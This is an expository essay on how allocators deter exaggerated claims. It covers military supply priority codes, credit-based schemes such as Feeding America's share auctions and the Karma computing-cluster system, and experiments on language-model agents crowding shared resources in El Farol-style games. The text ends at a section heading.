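The Army used code 05 because it gave the program access to protected stock of parts for new weapons, and because many packages had to reach units overseas in time. Reserving stock for urgent requests had thus given the Army a reason to mark ordinary requests as urgent. GAO recommended ending the blanket priority. According to GAO's later record of the case, the Department instead told the Army to separate its claims to stock from its claims to fast transport.

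### Commanders, software and monthly reports

The oldest remedy is to make commanders responsible for their units' codes. In March 1967 the Army in Vietnam required commanders or people they appointed to approve most high-priority codes. The 277,400 high-priority requests still arrived in the months that followed. Commanders gain from a false code as much as their clerks do, and some of the clerks said they had been following orders from superiors.

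GAO therefore proposed a "challenge" system, in which supply staff outside the unit could question a priority and return the request. Staff could not practically have checked all of the about 3,000 high-priority requests made each day, but they could easily have picked out those for furniture and glassware. The Army rejected the proposal, preferring to have commanders explain whenever high priorities exceeded 25 percent of their unit's requests. That limit was just below the average of 26.3 percent, and a unit that stayed under it could have used false codes for all its high-priority requests without explaining any of them.

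The number of high-priority requests that the center sent outside Vietnam fell from 56,786 in July 1967 to 32,238 in October. Part of that drop came from a new rule in late September, under which the center stopped forwarding requests for items it already had enough of on order. The figures therefore don't show how much more honest units had become.

Commanders still have the main responsibility. Under the Department of Defense manual, as amended in October 2019, the commander or someone the commander appoints in writing must review every request with urgency A or B before it leaves the unit. The armed services must also review their units' importance levels every year, inspect how units use the codes and discipline deliberate misuse. Outsiders have some control over importance, but the unit judges its own urgency. An inspector may find it hard to prove months later that a false claim was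 deliberate.

Software checks part of the code against the Defense Logistics Agency's list of units that may use importance level I, whose codes are 01, 04 and 11. If an unlisted unit uses 04, the software changes it to 06, and it changes 11 to 13. It reports most improper 01s without changing them, partly because the authorized unit's name may appear in a part of the form that the software did not yet read.

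Even after a downgrade, a unit can end up with a higher priority than it should have. A level V unit with urgency B should use 10. If it writes 04, the software changes the code to 06, which is four places too high. A stricter program would look up the unit's real importance level and correct the code to match, but it still couldn't tell whether the item was urgent.

The agency also produces a monthly list of suspected violations, which officials can view online. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Unauthorized Priority Designator Assignment Report* (2019) includes an example from June 2001, with 3,924 suspect requests from 259 military units and other offices. The software had downgraded 2,921 of them. The list makes repeat offenders easy to find, but it covers only improper use of importance level I. A level II unit that ordered salt shakers with code 02 would not appear on it.

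### When a costly claim reveals need

A unit has less reason to exaggerate if a false claim costs it something. Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, worked out when such costs help an allocator find those in greatest need and when they merely waste effort. Their model is general and does not deal with the armed forces. It has more claimants than items, and each claimant can overstate its need at a cost:

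claimant's gain = chance of receiving an item − η × exaggeration

A claimant gains 1 from receiving an item and loses η for each unit of exaggeration. The allocator wants the items to go where the need is greatest, but also cares how much claimants lose by exaggerating.

Suppose 1,000 units have needs spread evenly between 0 and 100 points, and the allocator has 500 items. An item is worth $100 to any unit, and each point of exaggeration costs $5, perhaps in time spent preparing false reports. A unit will therefore exaggerate by up to 20 points to get an item.

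If the allocator serves everyone who claims at least 50 points, the 700 units with a true need of 30 or more will all claim one of the 500 items. The allocator can solve this by raising the requirement to 70. Units with a true need below 50 then don't claim, because exaggerating enough to qualify would cost them more than the item is worth. All 500 items go to the units that need them most, but the 200 units with needs between 50 and 70 have to exaggerate to qualify. This costs them an average of $50 each, or $10,000 in total, a fifth of what all the items are worth.

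In this case, costly claims sorted the units correctly but wasted $10,000 of effort. The allocator can avoid most of the waste with a lottery for units near the dividing line. Suppose a claim of 40 has no chance of success, a claim of 60 is certain to succeed, and each point in between adds 5 percentage points to the chance. Exaggerating by one point then costs $5 and brings an expected gain of $5, so no unit benefits from it. The lottery eliminates the wasted effort, but on average 25 of the 500 items go to units with needs between 40 and 50.

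Li and Qiu proved that when there are many claimants and enough items for a sizable share of them, the best rule always includes some randomness near the cutoff for receiving an item. They also found that, for any range of needs, the allocator does best either to rank claimants strictly and accept the resulting exaggeration, or to reduce the differences in their chances until nobody exaggerates. When a great many claimants compete for a single item, a strict contest is nearly the best format, but the allocator still does noticeably better by adding some randomness among the very highest claims.

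If exaggeration is almost free, an allocator learns nothing from claims on a limited scale. Suppose a point costs 10 cents and nobody can claim more than 100. Even a unit with no need would spend $10 for an even chance of an item worth $100. All 1,000 units claim 100, and the allocator has to choose among them without knowing which need the item most. Military codes are closer to this case, since writing 02 takes no more effort than writing 12 and the scale stops at 01.

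The model assumes that every claimant values the item equally, but a unit with a grounded helicopter usually gains far more from a quick delivery than one that wants salt shakers. This difference should help the allocator, because a moderate cost could discourage the second unit without much affecting the first.

### Charges and penalties

A fee for urgent service would use this difference. If quick delivery is worth $10 to the unit that wants salt shakers and $500 to the one with the helicopter, a $20 fee would deter only the first. The fee would also help the supply agency pay for the faster service, whereas the effort in Li and Qiu's model is lost. But honest units would have to pay it too, and a rich headquarters might buy priority for its furniture more readily than a unit with little money left would for a repair part.

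A penalty for false claims spares honest units if inspectors judge correctly, but it has to be large when checks are rare. If inspectors examine one urgent request in 50, only a penalty above $500 will deter a unit that gains $10 from a false code. The auditors in Vietnam examined 106 of 277,400 high-priority requests, about one in 2,600. With random checks at that rate, the penalty would have to exceed $26,000.

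A Department of Defense study recommended a uniform fee for priority service in 1986, but the Department did not adopt it. GAO proposed a similar charge in 1991, along with a minimum charge for every request. The Department was then introducing a surcharge based on the value of the goods. At the 44.2 percent rate for electronics, a customer ordering 100 parts at $1 each would have paid a surcharge of $44.20 whether it sent one request or 100, so the surcharge gave customers no reason to combine requests. The surcharge was also the same whether a request was falsely coded 02 or correctly coded 12.

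The Department objected that the proposed fees would penalize some customers and chose a cheaper change. Since 1990, a unit has had to state on each high-priority request whether it needs fast transport. If it leaves this out, the shipment goes by routine transport. GAO recorded its recommendation as implemented because of this rule, although nobody had introduced a charge. The rule probably prevents some needless air freight, since a clerk who enters a high code out of habit no longer gets fast transport automatically. But the unit pays nothing to request fast transport, and it can still use a false code to get the last item in stock, even if the item then goes by routine transport.

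## Food banks and computing clusters that ration with credits

An allocator can charge for urgent requests without favoring rich units by using an *artificial currency* instead of real money. It gives each unit a budget of credits that the unit can spend only on the shared resource. A unit can still call any request urgent, but doing so leaves it fewer credits for later requests. Because the allocator issues the credits, it can base budgets on need instead of wealth.

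In *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources*, Elokda (2022) describes a system in which a unit that yields now is rewarded later. This works only if allocation is repeated. In a one-time allocation, leftover credits are worthless, so every unit spends all it has. Credits suit the food banks that Prendergast (2017) describes in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor*. They take part year after year, and over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that saves its credits seldom waits long for something it wants.

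### The queue before 2005

Feeding America, a US nonprofit, passes donated food to about 210 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. The food usually comes by the truckload, for example 25,000 pounds of surplus tinned fruit from a Walmart warehouse. Until 2005, Feeding America offered each load to the food bank at the head of a queue. A food bank's place depended on how much Feeding America had already offered it relative to its *Goal Factor*, a measure based mainly on the number of poor people in its area. The food bank had four to six hours to accept a load and paid for transport if it did. Refusing a load usually affected its place in the queue as much as accepting it would have, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared.

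As its designers intended, the queue gave a food bank with 1 percent more need about 1 percent more food. Food banks didn't submit requests, so they couldn't inflate them. But Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of their food and knew little about the rest. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. It also counted a pound of potato chips the same as a pound of peanut butter.

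Food banks in the queue didn't know how long they would wait for another load, which gave them a reason to take food they hardly needed, much as wartime shipyards took steel early. Altmann estimates in *Choice by Design* that food banks were about three times as likely to accept any given load under the queue as under the system that replaced it. The estimate comes from a simulation based on later bids, since Altmann had no record of decisions under the queue.

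### Bidding with shares

A committee of food bank directors, Feeding America staff and University of Chicago academics, including Prendergast, spent over a year working on a replacement. At the start, one director told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank." That director later became one of the system's most enthusiastic users.

The Choice System began in July 2005. Feeding America gave each food bank a balance of credits called *shares*, in proportion to its Goal Factor. Twice each weekday, food banks submit sealed bids for truckloads posted at least two hours earlier. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Sealed bids keep large food banks with more staff from waiting until the last minute to outbid small ones. At midnight, Feeding America hands out again all the shares that food banks spent that day:

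shares received = total shares spent that day × own Goal Factor ÷ sum of all Goal Factors

If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 1 percent of the total Goal Factor receives 100, whether or not it bought anything. Saved shares don't expire. When the yearly food supply grows, Feeding America issues proportionally more shares to keep prices roughly stable, so that past prices remain a useful guide.

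Wartime allotments of steel and other metals also limited what each agency could claim, but each metal had its own limit. With shares, a food bank can give up one good to get more of another.

Winning a truckload of the most popular goods could take more shares than a small food bank had. Food banks with a Goal Factor below the median can therefore borrow shares without interest and repay them with at least half of their later allocations. Two or more food banks can also bid together and split the load. From 2008 to 2011, about 11 percent of winning bids used credit. Joint bids won no more than 2 percent of loads, but the five food banks that used them most made half of their purchases that way.

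Some loads are worth less than the cost of collecting them. The Choice System lets food banks bid as low as −2,000 shares for these loads, and a food bank that wins with a negative bid receives shares from Feeding America for taking the load. The earlier queue penalized food banks for refusing such loads. *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016) reports that 43 percent of negative prices were at the limit, so even 2,000 shares may be too little for some loads.

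Food banks can also auction food from their own warehouses and keep the shares they earn, minus a 10 percent tax. This gives a food bank with too much stock a reason to release it. Food banks sold about 12 million pounds a year this way, a small part of the total. Some directors thought it unfriendly to charge other food banks for food they could have given them.

### Two food banks with different needs

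Suppose food banks A and B serve the same number of poor people and have 14,000 shares each. Local farms already give A more potatoes than it can use, while B is short of everything. Two truckloads of cereal and 14 of potatoes are available. A truckload of potatoes is worth nothing to A and 1 to B, and a truckload of cereal is worth 9 to A and 5 to B.

| Rule | A receives | Worth to A | B receives | Worth to B |
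|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 1 cereal, 7 potatoes | 9 | 1 cereal, 7 potatoes | 12 |
| Bidding | 2 cereal | 18 | 14 potatoes | 14 |

Food bank B will bid up to 5,000 shares for a load of cereal, because it can buy five loads of potatoes for that. Food bank A bids 7,000 for each of the two loads of cereal and wins both. B then buys all the potatoes at 1,000 shares a load, and both food banks are better off than under the queue.

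Suppose A tries to claim everything. If it buys seven loads of potatoes at 1,100 shares each, it has 6,300 shares left, enough for only one load of cereal. It ends up with what the queue would have given it, worth 9 instead of 18. A loses by exaggerating, and nobody has to check whether its claim was honest.

Bids still don't show exactly what a load is worth. Since winners pay their own bids, A would save shares by bidding just over 5,000 if it could guess B's limit. Prendergast had argued for charging the winner the second-highest bid to reduce such guesswork, but the committee preferred the simpler rule. Prendergast's analysis assumes that strategic bidding matters little because there are 210 food banks and many similar loads. This assumption is plausible overall but less so for a single load, since Altmann counted fewer than three bidders per load on average.

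Because there are so few bidders, they could also agree to keep prices low. Altmann considers collusion highly unlikely because it would hurt other food banks, and most managers care about helping people. Managers whose bonuses depend on their own units' results might be more willing to collude.

### Prices, savings and supply

Between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as many shares as 49 pounds of produce. Food banks needed cereal more because most already had plenty of produce from other donors and limited room to refrigerate more.

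Prendergast divided food into cheap and expensive kinds, and food banks into those that bought more expensive food than average (the *food rich*) and those that bought less (the *food poor*). The table shows yearly amounts in millions of pounds, assuming both groups spent the same fraction of their shares.

| | Cheap food | Expensive food |
|---|---|---|
| Average food bank under the queue | 1.91 | 0.57 |
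| Food rich under the Choice System | 1.15 | 0.69 |
| Food poor under the Choice System | 2.30 | 0.51 |

Food-rich food banks left more of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Food-poor food banks therefore received 66 percent more cheap food and 10 percent more expensive food than under the queue.

Saving shares is a fairly harmless kind of hoarding, because the food remains available to others. The danger is that a food bank could save enough shares to take many loads at once. Feeding America limits this by issuing no more shares to a food bank whose balance has reached 200,000.

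The savings also partly offset a flaw in the budgets. Shares depend on poverty and population, so a food bank with generous local donors gets as many as an equally large one with none. The committee did not want to correct for this with statistics on nearby food companies, because directors knew of too many exceptions. It settled for the tax on resold food, reasoning that a food bank with food to sell probably had enough.

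Small food banks seem to have done well. In the final version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) found that they acquired 72 percent more pounds of food per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition. Many had never bid online before 2005, so Feeding America ran a practice version for three months and offered to bid for any that found it too difficult. Food banks used that offer only when a director was on vacation. Small ones spent too little in the first six months, but within seven months 97 percent of all food banks had won a load.

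The supply of food also grew, from 200–220 million pounds a year before the change to 350–370 million in 2006 to 2011. In the first seven months after the change, food banks bought 192 million pounds, compared with about 140 million in a normal seven months. The timing suggests that the new system helped. This is plausible because Feeding America could show a load to every food bank at once, so it could accept donations that it might earlier have turned down for fear of not placing them in time. But every food bank switched on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and Prendergast notes that some of the extra food would have reached the poor in other ways.

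The gain from better matching is easier to attribute to the new rules, though its size depends on a model of what food is worth to each food bank. Prendergast's final estimate is that the reallocation raised the food's value by 21 percent, or $115 million a year. Altmann applied a different model to 26,617 auctions from 2014 to 2017 and estimated a gain equal to 32.7 percent more food, with about 88 percent of food banks better off. Prendergast helped design the system, so it is reassuring that an outsider's estimate is of similar size.

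Bidding accounts for only part of that gain. Altmann attributes 36 percent of it to letting food banks show how strongly they want a load, and 48 percent to offering many loads at once instead of one by one. An allocator might get some of the second benefit without a currency by showing units everything available that day before they choose.

### When an emergency costs more than the budget

In late 2025, a government shutdown disrupted programs that supply baby formula, and food banks across the country wanted the same goods at once. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) follows a Missouri food bank that won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares but lost the formula to a New York food bank. The formula went for 40,000 shares, more than the Missouri food bank had in its account.

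The high price shows that formula was scarce, but not that New York's families needed it more. Budgets grow with the number of poor people, so a large food bank can outbid a small one for a single truckload even if both are equally desperate. Borrowing and joint bids help small food banks compete. The committee had also created an appeals panel that could raise a food bank's Goal Factor by up to 50 percent for up to three years, for instance after a natural disaster, but by 2017 the panel had never met. Extra shares would help a food bank hit by a local disaster, but handing them out when every food bank is short of formula would mostly raise the price of formula.

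### Teams that hold on to computing capacity

Teams in the same company often share a cluster of computers, and their needs change quickly. In *Karma*, Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues (2023) examined records from Google and the database company Snowflake and found that, for 40 to 70 percent of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average.

If the company divides capacity once, according to what teams say at the start, teams have good reason to overstate their needs. In an example by Vuppalapati and colleagues, a team that honestly asks for 1 unit at first gets 3 units of useful capacity over five periods, because it can't get more when its work picks up. If it asks for 2 units at the start, it gets 5 units of useful capacity, but the extra unit sits idle until the team's work picks up.

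The company could instead apply the uniform rule, described earlier for retailers, separately in each period. A team would then gain nothing by claiming capacity it cannot use. But if spare units have even a small use, such as running unimportant jobs, the team does best to keep claiming them, because giving them up today would not entitle it to more tomorrow. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, cite a proof that when teams get some value from units beyond their main need, no rule that works without knowing future demand can both put every unit to its best use and ensure that teams never lose by reporting their needs honestly.

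### How Karma repays restraint

Vuppalapati and colleagues designed Karma to reward teams for capacity they lend. Each team has an equal fair share and is sure of getting a fraction α of it whenever it wants. The rest goes into a common pool, together with any guaranteed units that teams don't need. In each period:

- every team receives free credits for the part of its share that went into the pool
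- a team earns one credit for each of its unused guaranteed units that another team borrows
- a team pays one credit for each unit it borrows from the pool
- if the pool is too small, the team with the most credits borrows first.

The table adapts their example of three teams, A, B and C, that share 6 units. Each team starts with 6 credits and has a fair share of 2 units, of which 1 is guaranteed (α = 0.5). Figures are in the order A, B, C.

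| Period | Units wanted | Uniform rule | Karma | Credits afterwards under Karma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 4, 8, 9 |
| 3 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 6, 7, 11 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 4 | 7, 8, 9 |
| 5 | 2, 3, 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 8, 8 |
| Total | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 9, 5 | 8, 8, 8 | |

Each of the three teams wants 10 units in total. Under the uniform rule, C gets half as much as A because C's busy periods come when the others are also busy. Under Karma, C has built up 11 credits by the end of period 3, so it can borrow all 3 units in the pool in period 4.

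Suppose A claims to need 3 units in period 3, when it needs none. There is enough for everyone, so A gets them, but the machines sit idle. A spends 2 credits on the units it borrows and earns none for lending. Its deliveries in periods 4 and 5 stay the same, but it starts period 6 with 5 credits instead of 8, behind both other teams.

### The guarantees and their limits

Vuppalapati and colleagues proved that a team cannot increase its total useful capacity by overstating its demand in any period, and that groups of colluding teams can't either. Understating can help, but only if a team knows everyone's future demand. It could then get up to 1.5 times as much capacity as it would by reporting honestly, and a colluding group could get up to twice as much. If the team guesses wrong, its capacity can shrink by a factor of (n + 2) ÷ 2, where n is the number of teams. With 100 teams, it could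 end up with about a fiftieth of what it would have received by reporting honestly.

These proofs cover only α = 0, where no team has a guaranteed share, and they assume that a team gains nothing from spare capacity and that nobody runs out of credits. To keep teams from running out, the designers give each one a large starting balance. For 100 teams with 100 units each, they suggest 10 trillion credits, enough for about 31 years of borrowing at the maximum rate. Karma's credits therefore determine who goes first in a shortage but never prevent a team from borrowing, whereas a food bank can run out of shares.

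Karma also gives teams no way to express urgency. Teams request only a number of units, so Karma treats a request for a medical deadline the same as one for a routine backup. A team that has borrowed heavily and then faces an emergency may get only its guaranteed share. Raising α increases that share but leaves fewer units for repaying teams that have lent.

Unequal entitlements are easier to handle, because teams with larger shares spend fewer credits per borrowed unit. New teams start with the average balance, so a team with few credits could gain by leaving and rejoining under another name.

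Vuppalapati and colleagues ran Karma on a shared memory system with real workloads. Average performance matched that of the uniform rule, while the gap in performance between users shrank by a factor of up to about 2.4. This is good evidence that the credits even out capacity over time. The evidence on whether real teams stop overstating their needs still comes mainly from the proofs.

### Teams that would do better alone

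Karma can leave a team with less than it would have had by keeping its own machines. Suppose teams A and B each contribute 2 units, and α is 0.5, so each is guaranteed 1 unit a week. In the first week, A wants 2 units and B wants none. A spends a credit on the unit beyond its guarantee, and B earns a credit for lending a unit it didn't need. In the second week, both want 4 units, and Karma therefore gives 3 to B and 1 to A. A gets 3 units over the two weeks, although it never took more than its own 2 in a week and would have had 4 alone.

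Zahedi and Freeman simulated 50 users over 500 rounds with demand data from Google. Under Karma, about 36 percent of users did worse than they would have alone. Even the worst-off user typically got 96 percent of what its own machines would have provided, but a manager who notices the loss may still withdraw the team's machines from the pool.

Their alternative, LendRecoup, gives a team credit only for units that others needed, and lets it claim those units back later. In the two-week example, each team would get 2 units in the second week. No user in the simulation did worse than they would have alone, and the cluster did as much useful work in total as under Karma.

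Repaying lenders gives users a new way to manipulate the system. Zahedi and Freeman proved that no rule can use all capacity, repay lenders in this way, treat all users alike and also make honest reporting the best strategy over time. In their example, a user that hides its need for 1 unit in the first round gets 4.5 units over five rounds instead of 4. LendRecoup does prevent manipulation by users who think only about the current round.

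### Users who try to move the price

Some allocators set an internal price for scarce capacity and change it after every decision, for example to keep a cluster of graphics processors within its energy budget. Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet (2025), in *Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation*, show that users can exploit this, for instance by holding back requests so that the price falls before a round that matters more to them. In simulations, software users that learned from experience misreported their needs, and capacity went to the wrong users.

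In the remedy of Dai and colleagues, the allocator keeps prices fixed for many rounds at a time, charges the winner a payment that removes the immediate gain from lying, and adds some randomized rounds. Because prices change slowly and some rounds are random, users lose more now by lying than they can gain from it later. In the best version, the total loss compared with a perfect plan grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with 100 times as many rounds, the loss per round falls to about a tenth. No method could do much better, even with honest users.

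The result assumes that each user's needs vary independently from round to round around a fixed pattern. This would not hold in a cluster before a company-wide deadline. The result also requires the allocator to keep the payments, while Feeding America returns every spent share at midnight. Dai and colleagues note that schemes without money usually need stronger assumptions, such as advance knowledge of how users' needs vary, fixed fair shares or some ability to check what users say.

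## AI agents choosing a shared resource without talking to each other

A credit system needs an allocator that keeps accounts. Some shared resources, such as a wireless channel used by hospital devices from different makers, have no allocator. Each device decides alone whether to transmit and detects only afterwards how many others did.

The standard model of this problem is the *El Farol bar problem*, which the economist Brian Arthur named in 1994 after a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Every week, N people decide separately whether to go. The evening is pleasant if no more than C people go, and unpleasant otherwise. If everyone expects an empty bar, everyone goes, so the shared forecast turns out wrong. Arthur's simulated customers used various simple forecasting rules, and their attendance hovered near C with large fluctuations, according to *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability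 and Incentive Design* (2026). *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments on similar games, in which people chose whether to enter a market with limited room. Total entry settled close to capacity, although individual choices remained hard to predict.

### What random requests achieve

In the version for AI agents, each of N agents decides every round whether to request one unit of a resource, such as electricity or computing time, and the system can supply C units. A simple policy is for every agent to request with probability C/N, independently of the others. Demand then matches capacity on average:

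expected requests = N × C/N = C

variance of requests = C × (1 − C/N)

With three agents and one unit, each agent requests the unit with probability 1/3. The chance that nobody requests it is (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the chance that exactly one agent does is 3 × (1/3) × (2/3)² = 12/27. In the remaining 7/27 of rounds, or 25.9 percent, at least two agents request it and the system overloads.

| Agents | Units | Chance that each agent requests | Too many requests | Exactly enough | Some capacity idle |
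|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 25.9% | 44.4% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 29.6% | 44.4% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | 31.3% | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 7 | 2 | 2/7 | 32.1% | 31.9% | 36.0% |

This is a modest standard, since demand matches capacity in fewer than half of the rounds. Agents can reduce overload by requesting less often, but more capacity then goes unused. If four agents that share two units each request one with probability 1/4 instead of 1/2, overload falls to 5 percent of rounds, but some capacity is idle in 74 percent.

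### Three or four agents at the bar

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, February 2026) reported 43 experiments with three or four agents and one or two units, each lasting 30 to 100 rounds. The small models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the large ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models are far more capable than these.

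The agents knew N and C and saw the number of requests in the last five to ten rounds. They did not know that the other players were language models. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit when there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it stayed out when there was not. Otherwise it scored −1. Each agent's goal was to maximize its own score.

With four agents and two units, the large models overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds and the small ones in 53.8 percent, compared with 31.25 percent for the random baseline. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can be less safe as a group.

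Much of the gap may come from the scoring. An agent that requests wins if at most one of the other three does, and an agent that stays out wins only if all three request. If the others request with 50 percent probability, as in the baseline, requesting wins 50 percent of the time and staying out wins 12.5 percent, so a self-interested agent should always request. Requesting loses its advantage only once every agent requests with a probability of about 0.65, and the system then overloads in 57 percent of rounds. The small models did about as well as rational, selfish players would have. Such players would win 28 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for agents that followed the baseline, so this is another case of local optimization that harms everyone.

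The large models did worse than selfishness alone would predict, but the comparison with the small ones is weak. The 43 runs differed not only in the models but also in group size, capacity, personality prompts and how the researchers added randomness, and Mori and Johnson give no margins of error. Two of their figures also conflict unless they describe different runs. They place 19 of 20 agents from their large-model experiments with four agents in a category whose members joined an overload in about 21 percent of rounds on average. But overloading two units takes at least three requests, so an overload rate of 72.5 percent means that the average agent joined an overload in at least 54 percent of rounds.

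Personality prompts had a larger effect than model size. In groups of three large models sharing one unit, agents told that they were cautious and disliked crowds overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds. The figure was 70 percent for contrarians, 81 percent for agents that believed in trends and 89 percent for optimists. Caution also led to long waits. Across all the experiments, about a quarter of the agents seldom requested anything, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds.

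### Seven very small models

A month later, Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, reported experiments with seven agents and one to six units. The agents ran on language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough for a car or a medical device. They knew neither N nor C. Each model saw only a string of digits, the number of requests in recent rounds, and predicted the next digit. Outside software that did know C turned this prediction into a probability f that the next round's demand would fit within capacity. The agent then requested with probability

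p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

where p is its disposition. An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, and one with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five populations of increasing sophistication, starting with a random baseline. The others added learning, a mix of models or both, and the most sophisticated also let agents form groups with similar dispositions. When there were fewer than about half as many units of the resource as agents, the random baseline had the least overload. With more units, the two most sophisticated populations did best. With one unit for seven agents, the population with groups overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, while the baseline would do so in 26.4 percent.

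A simpler explanation than intelligence fits this pattern. In the two most sophisticated populations, the dispositions started evenly spaced between 0 and 1. If such agents make the same forecast, their request probabilities average exactly one half, however many units are available. The table compares the baseline with seven agents that always flip a fair coin.

| Units for seven agents | Overload if each requests with probability C/7 | Overload if each flips a fair coin |
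|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| 3 | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35.9% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 0.8% |

The coin-flippers do worse than the baseline with up to three units and better with four or more. The ranking of Johnson's populations reversed at the same point. When units are plentiful, the coin-flippers have low overload but waste capacity. With six units, they leave 2.5 idle on average, compared with about 0.3 under the baseline. Johnson likewise notes that in the population with groups, only about three or four agents requested on average, even when there was room for more.

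Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to give every car the same cheap software. Applying that advice needs care, because the simplest population did well by requesting with probability 2/7, which requires knowing both the number of agents and the number of places. The experiment is also weak evidence on whether more capable models do worse than less capable ones, since all of its models were tiny and none reasoned about the game.

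### Reading the same history alike

Mori and Johnson attribute the overloads to similar models drawing the same conclusion from the same short history. If there was only one request in each of the last two rounds, all four agents may infer that there is room and request at once. After that crowded round, they may all stay away.

If any two agents' choices have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is

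N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where p is now the probability that an agent requests. For 100 agents that share 50 units, independent requests have a standard deviation of 5. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 16.5, so even weak similarity matters in a large group.

Similarity cannot fully explain the overloads in Mori and Johnson's own experiments, however. If four agents each request half the time, demand averages two units, and three or more agents can request in at most two-thirds of rounds, no matter how their requests coincide. An overload rate of 72.5 percent therefore means that the agents requested too often on average. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated, but each optimist requested in about nine rounds out of ten.

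Other experiments measure similarity more directly. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name something, such as any city in the world, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two people. The models often explained correctly that they should choose something obscure, but then chose the same obscure answer as each other.

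It is less clear whether more capable models behave more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models' trading decisions and found that more capable pairs were more similar, even after accounting for how each model responded to mispriced shares. But in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two of the strongest models tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the game-theoretic benchmark in most kinds of two-player game. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible result when both players had to choose different actions. Unlike the agents at the bar, the models in this study knew they were playing against a copy of themselves.

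A strong model may also lose its advantage once many competitors use it. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents repeatedly chose between two sides. Each agent on the less crowded side gained a point, and the rest each lost one. When only one agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 0.11 points a round more than the agents on the weaker Flash-Lite. When six agents ran on Pro, they scored 0.33 points a round less than the Flash-Lite agents. This was a small pilot with at most three runs per setting. The reversal also does not require a better model, because any six agents that tend to choose the same side are likely to end up on the more crowded one.

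### Two servers and a success that everyone heard about

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) gives the clearest case of agents interpreting a shared history in the same way. In the study, 16 agents each had one computing job and four rounds to complete it. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. If a server received more jobs than it could process, a lottery decided which ones went through.

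In one test, both servers worked throughout, and GPT-6 Luna agents could see how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents went to server A, the ten that A rejected went to B, and the eight still left returned to A, so one server was idle in each of those rounds. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

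In the main experiment, server A was out of service for two rounds and then recovered, but the public status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. To see whether agents would discover the recovery, the researchers scripted the first two rounds and let the agents choose in the third. Without a note that A might recover, Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it in 1,152 decisions. When agents had the note and the status report also gave a separate observation time for each server and some other details, 58 percent of Luna's choices and 99 percent of Haiku's went to A. With the note but a shorter report, almost no agent tried A.

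The researchers then scripted a third round in which one agent succeeded at A. Nine jobs remained for the final round, but the two servers could complete only eight in total. The researchers showed a record of the success at A to only some of the groups.

| Model | Jobs completed, record withheld | Jobs completed, record shared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
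| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 |

Only Sol clearly benefited from the news. Without the news, Sol's agents mostly crowded onto B, while Luna and Haiku already sent about half their requests to A, which kept both servers busy. With the news, every model except Gemini sent almost all its requests to A, leaving B idle. Gemini sent too many to B, the smaller server, which received about two-thirds of its requests.

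The agents were not even serving their own interests. When all nine choose A, each has a 6 in 9 chance of success, but any one of them could guarantee success by switching to B. They also could not have done much better by each making the same calculation, because nine agents who choose independently with the same probabilities can complete at most 7.4 jobs on average. Reaching that average requires each to choose A about 74 percent of the time.

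Crowding reduces the number of jobs completed when the deadline is close and the favored server cannot handle all the agents. When only six jobs remained, or when the agents had one more round, Luna and Haiku completed as many jobs as the servers allowed despite crowding.

### Crowding without a stockroom

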